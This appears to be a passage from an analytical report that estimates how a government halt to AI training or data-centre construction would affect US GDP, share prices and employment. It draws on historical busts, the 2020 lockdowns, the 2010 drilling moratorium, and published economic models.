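| How much the holders had borrowed | Mostly little | $30 or more per dollar of their own | About $1 per dollar in business development companies |
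| What followed | A mild recession | A financial crisis | Unknown |

In the second and third rows, AI looks more like telecom. But the projects themselves have borrowed about as large a share of their costs as American home buyers do. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt typically pays for 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and their power supply. In Meta's Hyperion project, it pays for about 90 percent. Meta's guarantee makes that debt safer than a mortgage, at least once the campus is open.

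Slok expects an AI bust to be slower and more orderly than earlier technology busts. In *AI and Financial Stability* (2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, he argues that the late-1990s boom depended on shares and short-term bank credit, whereas much of the money for AI now comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which can wait many years to get it back.

This is a fair point about sudden withdrawals. But the fragile funding of the 1990s led to what Slok himself calls the mildest post-war recession, so patient lenders can't be the main reason a bust is mild. Slok's employer, Apollo, is also a large private lender and has a stake in the business he is assessing. And he assumes that demand for computing power will keep growing, which a government could prevent. In the same paper, he lists regulatory intervention as a possible cause of losses across many investors'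 portfolios at once.

An infrastructure boom can cause a financial crisis without any exotic securities, as the railway boom did in 1873. That September, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from other banks, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and the economy shrank until 1879. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* also links overinvestment in railways to the panics of 1893 and 1896. The United States had no deposit insurance at the time and no central bank to lend to sound banks in a panic, so the same losses would probably do less damage today.

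Trains kept running after the railway bust of 1873, and people still use fibre laid by companies that went bankrupt. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist quoted in The Indian Express, finds this reassuring because the infrastructure can support later productivity gains. It is less reassuring for AI, because rails last for decades, while the chips that make up much of a data centre's cost may be obsolete within a few years. A full halt could leave those chips underused for most of their useful life, though a halt only to construction would keep them in use.

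### Whether AI borrowing fits the pattern that precedes crises

*Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), a study in the Journal of Finance by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues, tests whether booms give warning of a crisis. It covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and looks for two things happening together in the same sector:

- **Rapid credit growth.** The sector's debt, as a share of GDP, has risen over three years by more than in four-fifths of the cases in the sample.
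- **Rapid price growth.** The matching asset prices, after inflation, have risen over three years by more than in two-thirds of the cases. For businesses these are share prices, and for households they are house prices.

When credit and asset prices had both grown quickly, a financial crisis began within three years in about 40 percent of cases, compared with about 7 percent when neither had.

American households clearly don't meet the first condition, because their debt has fallen substantially relative to GDP since 2008. Businesses may meet the second, since share prices rose steeply between 2023 and 2026. Whether they also meet the first depends on total business borrowing, not just borrowing for AI.

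The Federal Reserve counted more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt for advanced computing, or about 3.4 percent of GDP. Even if companies had borrowed all of it in the past three years, that rise would probably not put a country in the study's top fifth. Total American business debt also fell relative to GDP for several years after 2020. AI lending therefore probably doesn't meet the study's definition yet, unless other companies have also started to borrow heavily.

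That could change. If debt funds 60 percent of the $9 trillion in Van Nieuwerburgh's October estimate, AI companies and their landlords will borrow about $5.4 trillion by 2032. Before repayments, this would add roughly 5 percentage points to business debt every three years. A modest increase in other companies' borrowing might then be enough. The measure could also understate the risk because it leaves out leases that have not started.

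About 40 percent of cases in the danger zone had a crisis within three years. The other 60 percent include many booms that faded slowly or continued. A government that halted construction would end this boom suddenly, so the 40 percent figure might understate the risk from a halt in an economy that already met both conditions.

### Why recoveries from burst bubbles are slow

Krugman thinks the recession after an AI bust would probably be worse than the one in 2001, though he is very unsure how deep it would be. He worries more about the recovery, which he expects would be slow, with high unemployment for several years, even if the recession were short and shallow.

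The record since 2000 supports him. The 2001 recession officially ended that November, but unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3 percent. Employment did not return to its pre-recession level until early 2005. After the 2007–2009 recession, that recovery took until 2014.

Recessions that the Federal Reserve causes by raising interest rates have often ended more quickly than those that follow bubbles. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982 and fell to a little over 7 percent within two years. Families had postponed buying houses and cars because interest rates were high, and they bought them when rates came down. After a bubble, however, companies already own more cable or office space than they can use, so lower rates don't give them a reason to build more.

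A halt would differ from earlier busts because the government would stop construction while customers still wanted more computing power. If it lifted the halt after a year, orders for data centres might return quickly. If the halt had no end date, builders and suppliers would have to find other work, as they do after a bubble. Krugman's warning about slow recoveries therefore applies much better to an indefinite halt than to a short one.

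### The closures of 2020

In March 2020, state governors began to close shops, restaurants, offices and factories to slow the spread of Covid-19. California ordered residents to stay at home on 19 March, and New York's order took effect three days later. Most other states followed within about two weeks.

The governors had ample warning of the economic damage. On 22 March James Bullard, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said that unemployment could reach 30 percent in the second quarter. In late April the Congressional Budget Office predicted that GDP would fall by about 12 percent in the second quarter and unemployment would average 16 percent in the third.

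The actual losses were smaller but still large. GDP fell by about 8 percent in the second quarter. Unemployment peaked at just under 15 percent in April and averaged about 9 percent in the third quarter. The recession lasted two months, the shortest on record.

Congress paid for much of the damage. On 27 March President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Two later laws brought the total to about $5 trillion, nearly a quarter of a year's GDP. That total included roughly $800 billion in loans to small businesses, most of which the government later forgave. American households had more disposable income in 2020 than in 2019, despite the lost jobs.

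The Covid lockdowns are a weaker counterexample than they seem to the claim that no government knowingly causes a recession, because many people would have stayed at home without orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data on visits to more than two million businesses to compare neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them.

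If the same proportion held for GDP, the orders reduced that quarter's output by about 0.9 percent, and fear of the virus caused most of the rest of the decline. This is a rough guess because visits to shops don't measure factory work or government services. Still, it weakens the counterexample, because the governors ordered a stop that had already partly begun and could reasonably expect a recession whatever they did.

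An AI halt would lack most of the conditions that made the closures possible:

- **Visible danger.** Most of the harm that a halt is meant to prevent would still lie in the future.
- **Who decides.** Governors issued the closure orders. Trump asked people to stay at home, but within days he was pressing to reopen the country by Easter. A national halt to AI would need the president or Congress.
- **How long it lasts.** Most people expected the closures to end within weeks or months. A halt might last until researchers could show that more capable models were safe, and nobody knows how long that would take.

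Halting construction would reduce GDP by an estimated 1.5 to 2.4 percent, even with a 25 percent fall in share prices. That is far less than the 8 percent the economy lost in one quarter of 2020. The estimate leaves out panic and a credit crunch. The government could compensate laid-off builders for a small fraction of the $5 trillion it spent on pandemic relief.

### The drilling suspension of 2010

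On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. In late May, with oil still flowing from the well, the Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling for six months.

The order resembled a construction halt for AI. It stopped work on new deepwater wells, including 33 already being drilled, but let existing wells keep producing oil. Companies kept earning revenue from those existing wells but lost future output, and drilling crews lost work.

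A federal judge blocked the suspension in June, and the administration issued a new one in July. By then it had estimated internally that the suspension would eliminate about 23,000 jobs, but it went ahead because it did not trust the industry's safety equipment or its own inspectors. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, predicted a smaller loss of about 8,000 jobs in the Gulf states and $2.1 billion in output in a study for an industry-backed group.

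In September a government report estimated that the suspension would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and reduce spending in the region by about $1.8 billion. Most rig owners had kept their crews, partly because they expected drilling to resume. The administration lifted the suspension in October, seven weeks early, but until the end of February 2011 it approved no new deepwater wells of the kind it had banned.

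Later research found even less damage. In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist who had worked in the Obama White House, compared the oil-producing parishes of coastal Louisiana with other places and found that employment and wages in those parishes had risen. But BP, the company responsible for the well, was spending billions of dollars on clean-up and compensation, which hid some of the losses from the suspension.

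BP also set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the suspension, but far fewer applied than it had planned for. The government had no comparable fund for the oil companies. ATP Oil & Gas, which had borrowed heavily to develop deepwater wells, went bankrupt in 2012 and blamed the suspension. Companies such as CoreWeave would be in a similar position after an AI halt.

The suspension shows that a government will order a halt even when it expects thousands of people to lose their jobs, and that early forecasts of job losses can be too high. The lost spending was only about 0.01 percent of GDP, though, so the suspension isn't evidence that a government would accept a recession. A halt to AI construction would directly cost 50 to 100 times that share. Other drilling companies also had a reason to keep their crews, because they could see that drilling would resume once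 they met new safety rules.

The disaster also came before the halt, which gave the administration public support and left a rich company responsible for much of the bill. If a government stopped AI construction before a disaster, it would have to decide whether to compensate workers and lenders with taxpayers' money or let them bear the losses.

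## What models and experts say a stop would cost

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modeled how stocks would react if governments ordered an AI pause, whereas most forecasts of an AI downturn begin with investors losing confidence. He published the model partly because he was worried about his own shares and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his central case, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent a year later.

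McCluskey's model covers share prices and AI companies' revenue, but not output or jobs. Other economists have estimated how an AI bust would affect both, and their work can be combined with McCluskey's to estimate a rough cost in GDP.

### A two-year pause from 2028

In McCluskey's scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028. His main assumptions are:

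- Spending on training falls by 90 percent. Computing power becomes cheaper, so customers use more of it for inference.
- AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they would have reached without the pause.
- Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent, because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the research they want to stop.
- After the pause, moderate regulation lets capabilities improve at half the unrestricted rate.

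This scenario is closest to a training halt, since companies keep earning money from existing models. AI revenue falls by only 2 percent in 2028 and grows by a third in 2029, while the pause is still in effect. Share prices fall much further, because investors pay for profits they expect many years from now.

| Part of the market | Value before the pause | Change at once | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
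| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

Companies outside AI account for more than half of the rebound. McCluskey expects investors to overreact for a while because they become more cautious and some receive margin calls. He predicts interest rates in 2029 of roughly 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without one. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, which helps companies that never depended on AI.

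### What drives the 28 percent

McCluskey reran the model with different assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Range he tried | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5–31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | Low to high | 22.2–31.2% |
| Yearly growth of computing power | 40% to 80% | 24.1–30.8% |
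| Progress allowed after the pause | 75% to 30% of the unrestricted rate | 24.5–30.3% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5–29.6% |

When he varied the first two together, the fall ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 percent. A comparison Furman made in the conversation that Krugman published gives some reason to prefer a low value for the second. Furman likened new models to cars that can go 1,000 miles an hour, which racing drivers want, though the old car is fine for most people. If Furman is right, a ban on new training would leave most of AI's present usefulness intact.

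The length of the pause hardly matters because most of the loss comes after it ends. AI companies would lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2028 and 2029, the two pause years. That is less than 2 percent of the revenue they would lose through 2040, which is worth $112 trillion in today's money. The rest of the loss comes from slower progress after the pause and from growing from a smaller base.

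None of these tests changes McCluskey's most extreme assumption, that without a pause annual GDP growth would rise gradually to 30 percent by 2040. He offers this mainly as a guess about what markets will believe in 2028. If growth climbed in equal steps from 3 percent in 2028, the economy would be almost seven times as large by 2040, compared with about a third larger at a steady 2.5 percent.

A standard formula shows why this expectation matters so much. If profits grow at a constant rate forever, a share is worth

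price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate).

Take a company that will earn $1 per share next year, with these invented rates:

- Investors require an 11 percent return and expect 8 percent growth. The share is worth $33.
- A pause lowers the required return to 7 percent and expected growth to 3 percent. The share is now worth $25, a fall of 25 percent.
- If investors had required 7 percent and expected only 3.5 percent growth before the pause, the share would have been worth about $29. The same pause would then have cost them about 12 percent.

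The loss would be larger without McCluskey's lower interest rates. Under the formula, if growth fell to 3 percent while the required return stayed at 11 percent, the share would lose more than 60 percent of its value.

Investors in late 2026 show little sign of expecting 30 percent growth, but some may be paying for a small chance of it. Furman said Anthropic's valuation doesn't require a high probability that it will take over everything in the world. A 5 percent chance of an outcome worth $20 trillion adds $1 trillion to a company's value today. A pause could wipe out that $1 trillion even though most investors thought the outcome unlikely.

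The 28 percent seems to rest more on judgement than on calculation. Another line of McCluskey's results puts the loss of market value implied by the missing revenue at $840 trillion, but all the AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause. Other settings must therefore scale the loss down to something plausible. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary.

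He also starts from very high share prices. Just before the pause, his five hyperscalers are worth more than the Magnificent Seven were in October 2025. Part of the loss in his model is therefore gains that shareholders had only recently made. Households adjust their spending slowly, so they would have had little time to raise it in response to those gains.

McCluskey has a large financial stake in AI companies. In the comments on his post, he says that shares in the memory maker Micron make up about a third of his wealth and that he also owns Alphabet, Dell and the chip-equipment maker ASML. He was selling 1 to 2 percent of his AI shares a week. But he has also donated to groups that prepare for a pause and says he will probably support one when it becomes politically feasible, so it isn't obvious which way his interests would bias the estimate.

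He expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, but he also expects significant pressure for a strong one from voters worried about their jobs. He doesn't predict which would prevail, so the only person here to have modelled a pause does not conclude that its cost would rule it out.

### Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's model

Federal Reserve staff have used FRB/US, a model of the American economy, since the 1990s. Its several hundred equations describe how households, companies and investors respond to changes in income, interest rates and share prices. Economists estimate the effect of a change by running the model with and without it and comparing the results. Furman did this for the data-centre boom alone, and then for the boom plus the accompanying rise in share prices.

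His estimates, 0.3 percent of GDP for the building and 0.6 percent for both, are so small partly because of imports and partly because the model includes the Federal Reserve's response. The boom adds demand to an economy that already has full employment and inflation above target, so interest rates rise and people invest less in housing.

Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommended Furman's simulation to anyone who wants a "general equilibrium" view, which includes how the rest of the economy adjusts. Simply adding up lost spending leaves that out. Furman warns, however, that his result comes from one model and isn't definitive. He also excludes any productivity that AI has added.

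A construction halt would cost more than Furman's estimate of 0.3 percent, which covers only the effect of the boom. He compares the boom with an economy that still has some data-centre building, and a halt would stop that building too. A halt would also leave the Federal Reserve less time to respond than a gradual decline would.

Furman nevertheless thinks a complete stop to building and a 30 percent fall in share values would not by themselves cause a recession. The 1987 crash offers some support for this view. The S&P 500 lost a fifth of its value in one day that October, and the economy kept growing.

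*Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, in The Business Times, reports that large banks expect growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027. If people spend 1 cent less for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, as Furman assumes, the fall in shares would take 0.6 percent off GDP, and stopping construction would take off another 0.5 to 1 percent. The economy would still grow by 0.3 to 1.4 percent, so Furman's claim holds on his own assumptions, though only just at the lower end.

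He is more worried about jobs than this arithmetic suggests. According to IBTimes UK, he fears that companies would use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent. A training halt would not prevent this, because companies could still replace workers with existing models.

### What other forecasters expect

Estimates of how much the AI boom adds to annual growth are fairly close. Furman puts it at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points and Mark Zandi of Moody's at 0.7. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, suggests a bit under 1 point, including the wealth effect, and says this is "not the whole story" of why the United States has avoided a recession. Economists quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed about a third of growth in late 2025 to AI investment and gains in technology shares.

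If the boom merely stopped adding to growth, an economy growing at 2.5 percent would slow to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. A recession would require the boom to reverse, with either construction falling or households losing the wealth they had already gained.

Menzie Chinn considered such a reversal on Econbrowser. He lists a change in the "perceived policy environment" among its possible causes, so his reasoning applies to a halt as well as to a commercial disappointment. His argument uses multipliers, which measure how much GDP changes for each dollar of spending after the recipients spend part of it again. Computer investment and computer imports roughly cancel out in GDP, so if both have about the same multiplier, ending them together would leave GDP almost unchanged.

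Chinn doesn't count data-centre buildings, which American workers put up, but he says including them through 2025 would not change the overall picture. That leaves falling share prices as the main danger. Chinn concludes that growth would stay positive, though he ends with "So who knows." He considers a $3 trillion loss of share wealth, and the loss in McCluskey's pause is nearly seven times as large.

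*AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a May 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, also concludes from import figures that an AI bust might not send the economy into a steep decline. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points to growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports and 0.4 points after.

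Much of the damage would fall on other countries. In October 2025 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics modelled a technology downturn that reduced world growth to 1.7 percent in 2026, as Fortune (2025) reported. In that scenario, GDP in Canada, Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia was at least 1.5 percent below the firm's baseline by 2027. Slater of Oxford Economics called the effects "far from negligible" but thought the risks were more contained than in the dot-com bubble. Companies have borrowed and built much more since the October forecast.

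The Federal Reserve has begun to prepare its own scenarios. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described three of them on 16 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*. In the first, AI makes both workers and companies richer. In the second, output grows quickly but many people lose their jobs. In the third, AI earns less than investors hoped, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises noticeably.

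Warsh added that the economy would eventually recover from the bust, but without the productivity gains, the Russian news agency Prime reported. He presented the scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and gave no figures for the losses. The scenarios show that the central bank takes a bust seriously enough to plan for one, but not that it expects a crisis.

Finance professors disagree about how much AI investment endangers the broader economy. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of them about this risk and whether the flow of money between AI companies adds to it. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (October 2026) includes six of their answers.

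On the first question, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania saw a risk because hyperscalers dominate the share indices and have borrowed more. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed, but thought the expected benefits made the gamble very favourable. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He compared AI to the bet on the internet in 1999 and said the biggest dangers are events that hit many industries, such as a war or a financial crisis.

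The answers on circular financing matter more for a halt. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought such financing made the industry more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought it protected everyone else, because a chip supplier that lends to its customers takes losses that banks or pension funds would otherwise bear. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. He recalled that telecom suppliers such as Lucent lent to their customers in 1999, but noted that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow.

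Harvey's comparison is reassuring about an ordinary bust, but less so about a construction halt, which would stop most of the orders that produce Nvidia's cash. Parker's point holds up better in a halt, because Nvidia's shareholders could lose a great deal of money before any bank did.

### Adding the losses together

A rough estimate of what a halt would cost the US economy needs three numbers.

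1. **Lost building work.** A construction halt directly removes 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP. The middle of that range is about $240 billion a year.
2. **Lost share wealth.** McCluskey's pause takes $20 trillion off the value of the S&P 500.
3. **Lost household spending.** At 2.7 cents per dollar of lost wealth, $20 trillion reduces spending by $540 billion a year, or about 1.7 percent of GDP.

The total is $780 billion, or 2.4 percent of GDP. It adds the cost of a ban on construction to the share-price losses from something close to a training halt, so it applies to a government that orders both.

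The $20 trillion is only a rough estimate of American households' losses, because foreigners own part of the S&P 500 and American households own shares outside it. If households own $65 trillion of shares, McCluskey's 27.8 percent fall would cost them $18 trillion. A podcast episode, The Indicator from Planet Money's *How to make $35 trillion ... disappear* (2025), also uses $20 trillion for American households' losses in a crash like the dot-com bust. But The Economist counts shares as only 21 percent of household wealth, or about $40 trillion. If that is right, McCluskey's fall would cost households $11 trillion.

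The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as above.

| What changes | Low value | High value | Total loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cut per dollar of lost wealth | 1 cent | 5 cents | 1.4–3.9% |
| Share wealth that households lose | $11 trillion | $26 trillion | 1.7–2.9% |
| Direct loss of building work | 0.5% of GDP | 1% of GDP | 2.2–2.7% |

The total depends most on the wealth effect. Even without the 5-cent estimate, which is well above the others, raising the effect from 1 to 3.2 cents raises the total from 1.4 to 2.8 percent. The amount of construction affects the total least, although it gets the most attention from politicians. Studying how shareholders spend would therefore do more to narrow the estimated cost of a halt than counting data centres.

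Households would spread the cut over more than a year. If they made half of it in the first year, the loss that year would be $510 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Subtracting that from the banks' forecasts for 2027 leaves growth of 0.3 to 0.9 percent. If households made the whole cut at once, growth would be between about −0.5 and 0.1 percent. The podcast's crash scenario has a similar result, with growth falling by 2 percentage points to about zero.

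This calculation leaves out the spending that builders and waiters would cut if they lost their jobs. If each lost dollar led to another 50 cents of lost spending, the total would rise from 2.4 to 3.7 percent of GDP. But the calculation also assumes that the Federal Reserve and Congress do nothing, which is too pessimistic.

### What interest-rate cuts could replace

As of late 2026, most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times over the next four months and inflation to stay above the Fed's 2 percent target through 2027, according to The Business Times. Higher rates would give the Fed more room to cut after a halt. A halt would also remove one of the reasons for the increases. Warsh said in October that AI was adding to inflation because it had raised demand before it raised supply.

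Some interest rates would probably fall without any decision by the Federal Reserve. Krugman's *AI Versus Everything Else* calls the AI boom the main cause of the sharp rise in long-term rates. He argues that AI companies keep borrowing at these rates because chips lose their value quickly anyway, while the same rates make houses and offices, which last for decades, much harder to pay for.

Housing has plenty of room to recover, because mortgage rates near 7 percent put off buyers and give builders little reason to expand. Home building is roughly 4 percent of GDP, so it would have to grow by about a fifth to replace $240 billion of lost data-centre work. That is possible over two or three years but not in a few months, since builders need land and permits and families have to feel safe enough to take on a mortgage.

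Krugman's argument works only while the economy is close to full employment. If a halt caused a deep recession, companies and families would borrow too little at any interest rate. The Federal Reserve could then buy large amounts of bonds to push long-term rates down further, as it did after 2008 and in 2020. Harris, in *AI is sneaking up on the Fed. Will Warsh be ready?*, doubts that Warsh would do this, because Warsh wants the Federal Reserve to own fewer bonds. Harris, who runs a consultancy, wrote before Warsh took office, so this is a guess about how Warsh would act under pressure.

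### Whether Washington would pay

The federal government could replace lost spending by sending people money or by hiring the idle builders for other projects. But its debt already exceeds 100 percent of GDP. The Indicator from Planet Money puts it at about 120 percent and warns that this leaves less room for a rescue than there was in the dot-com bust. The yearly deficit is above 6 percent of GDP, as Bernstein pointed out in the conversation with Krugman and Furman that Chapman describes in *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown*.

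Still, the government could afford to replace the lost spending. Replacing all of the lost building work for a year would cost about $240 billion and add 0.75 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio. Replacing the lost household spending as well would bring the cost to 2.4 percent of GDP, about a tenth of what Congress spent on pandemic relief. Investors might demand higher interest from a government that already borrows so much, but a construction halt would also end a large competing demand for their money.

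Political disagreement may limit the government's response to an AI bust more than a lack of money would. Krugman expects the response to be inadequate. In the November conversation, he predicted that if a bust came within two years, there would be no fiscal response at all, because the White House and Congress would be unable to agree. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, while Trump remained president.

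Furman would not predict what Trump would do, but he noted that Trump had acted aggressively during the pandemic and suggested that Trump might like to sign stimulus cheques again. The record of divided government is also evidence against Krugman's forecast. In March 2020 a Democratic House, a Republican Senate and Trump agreed on the first large relief law within weeks. In early 2008 a Democratic Congress and President George W. Bush agreed on tax rebates before most people knew that a recession had begun.

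Krugman was also talking about a bust that nobody chose. If Congress passed a law to halt AI, the same majority could include unemployment benefits, public works and help for stranded borrowers in the bill, and could delay the halt until the money was ready. A president who ordered a halt without Congress would have to ask legislators for relief, and they might prefer to let him take the blame.

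## How the cost depends on the form and date of a halt

The estimate of 2.4 percent of GDP assumes that a government halts both training and construction. A government could instead halt only one of them, phase the halt in over several years, or wait until AI companies are much larger or already in trouble. These choices change how large the loss is and who bears it.

### How AI companies divide their computing power

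A training halt directly affects only the computers that develop new models. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share sale that disclosed how it divides its computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates that at most 27 percent of the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and up to 7 percent to free users. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

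Other companies also spend more on research than on serving their users. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's figures come from TechSpot, except the forecast, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

| Company and period | Computing for research and training | Computing for users | Research share |
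|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion or more | $3.0 billion or less | 66% or more |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (rough) | $10.6 billion | $7.5 billion | 59% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| OpenAI, forecast through 2030 | $440 billion | $225 billion | 66% |

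The OpenAI row for 2025 is rough because it counts everything OpenAI paid Microsoft from its research budget as computing, and the whole cost of revenue as the cost of running models. Research doesn't seem to become less important as a company gains customers. At Anthropic, research's share rose from about half to two-thirds in a year when revenue grew 14-fold.

How much of this work a training halt stops depends on how the law defines training. The final run, which produces the model that a company releases, took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest went to smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. If Anthropic resembles OpenAI, a law against final runs alone would free only about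 6 percent of its computers. A law that also covered experiments could free ten times as many, but inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden experiments from permitted work on existing models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If research takes two-thirds of their share, even a strict training halt would free at most about a third of the world's AI computers. The fraction may be higher by now, since *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

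### Whether other users would take the freed chips

If a third of all AI computers became idle, the remaining users would have to use 50% more computing power to keep every machine busy. If their use doubled every year, that would take about seven months. Anthropic would need longer, because it would have to roughly triple what it serves to customers and free users to fill its machines, and its cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold over the past year.

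Until October 2026, the evidence suggested that customers were waiting for computing power. Anthropic's prospectus describes more demand than its available computing power can meet. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record capital expenditure. Rental prices for Nvidia's H200 chip had risen 160 percent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published these figures, but they come from a company that tracks rental prices.

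The rental market for AI chips weakened in November. An executive who rents some of Nvidia's most advanced servers said their multi-year rental prices fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell capacity and 23 percent wanted to buy. Hourly prices fell less, by 8.8 percent for the B200 chip between 8 and 24 November. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reports that some price trackers think rents have been fairly stable, so the problem may be that the wrong companies hold the chips.

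World Journal also reports that total spending on AI has stalled, partly because customers haven't increased their use in line with falling prices. McCluskey assumes that cheaper computing would attract more use after a training halt. If it doesn't, many of the chips freed by the halt would go unused.

Existing data centres would probably keep running even if rents fell sharply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner who needed to recover the upfront cost over six years, as well as cover operating costs, would need about $7.2 billion a year in rent. If rent fell to $3 billion, it would still exceed the operating cost, so the owner would lose less by staying open than by closing, but might default on its loans even with the data centre in full use.

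A training halt could still raise the value of existing capacity, but only if companies cancelled enough new data centres to offset the chips freed from training. Customers might also use more computing by letting existing models work longer on each problem, since they could not expect better ones.

### Why AI shares would fall even if sales held up

Serving customers is very profitable for Anthropic. It keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running the models, or 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 at $693 million. Without the $5.9 billion it spent on research computing, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of more than $5 billion.

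But Anthropic could not simply stop paying for computing. An earlier version of its prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned computing spending, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Its five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the machines, while its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. The company signed these contracts because it expects better models to bring in far more money. It has $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably cover the gap for two years or more if revenue stayed flat.

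OpenAI has less financial room. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027. World Journal relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had trouble raising money even after it lowered its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Investors who already hesitate would have less reason to fund OpenAI if a halt barred it from building a successor to its current model.

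The share price of a frontier laboratory depends mainly on its successor models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI help build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A halt would bind the rivals too, so it would remove the fear of falling behind. But it would also remove the growth investors are paying for, and laboratories with similar, frozen models might have to compete on price.

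The contracts also determine which suppliers lose money first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would still receive minimum payments from Anthropic. SpaceX rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic under a deal worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic could end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX has secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

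### What a construction halt hits first

A construction halt would deprive builders and chip makers of orders, but laboratories would keep most of their customers. Cancelling a one-gigawatt data centre before work starts removes $38 billion of spending, more than 40 times the annual cost of operating a finished one. Memory chip suppliers would lose orders along with Nvidia, because high-bandwidth memory accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI.

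Owners of finished data centres would gain because they would face less new competition. Nvidia's losses would depend on whether the law let owners replace worn-out chips. If chips last six years, owners would replace about a sixth of the existing stock each year, which would leave Nvidia with far fewer orders than it has now.

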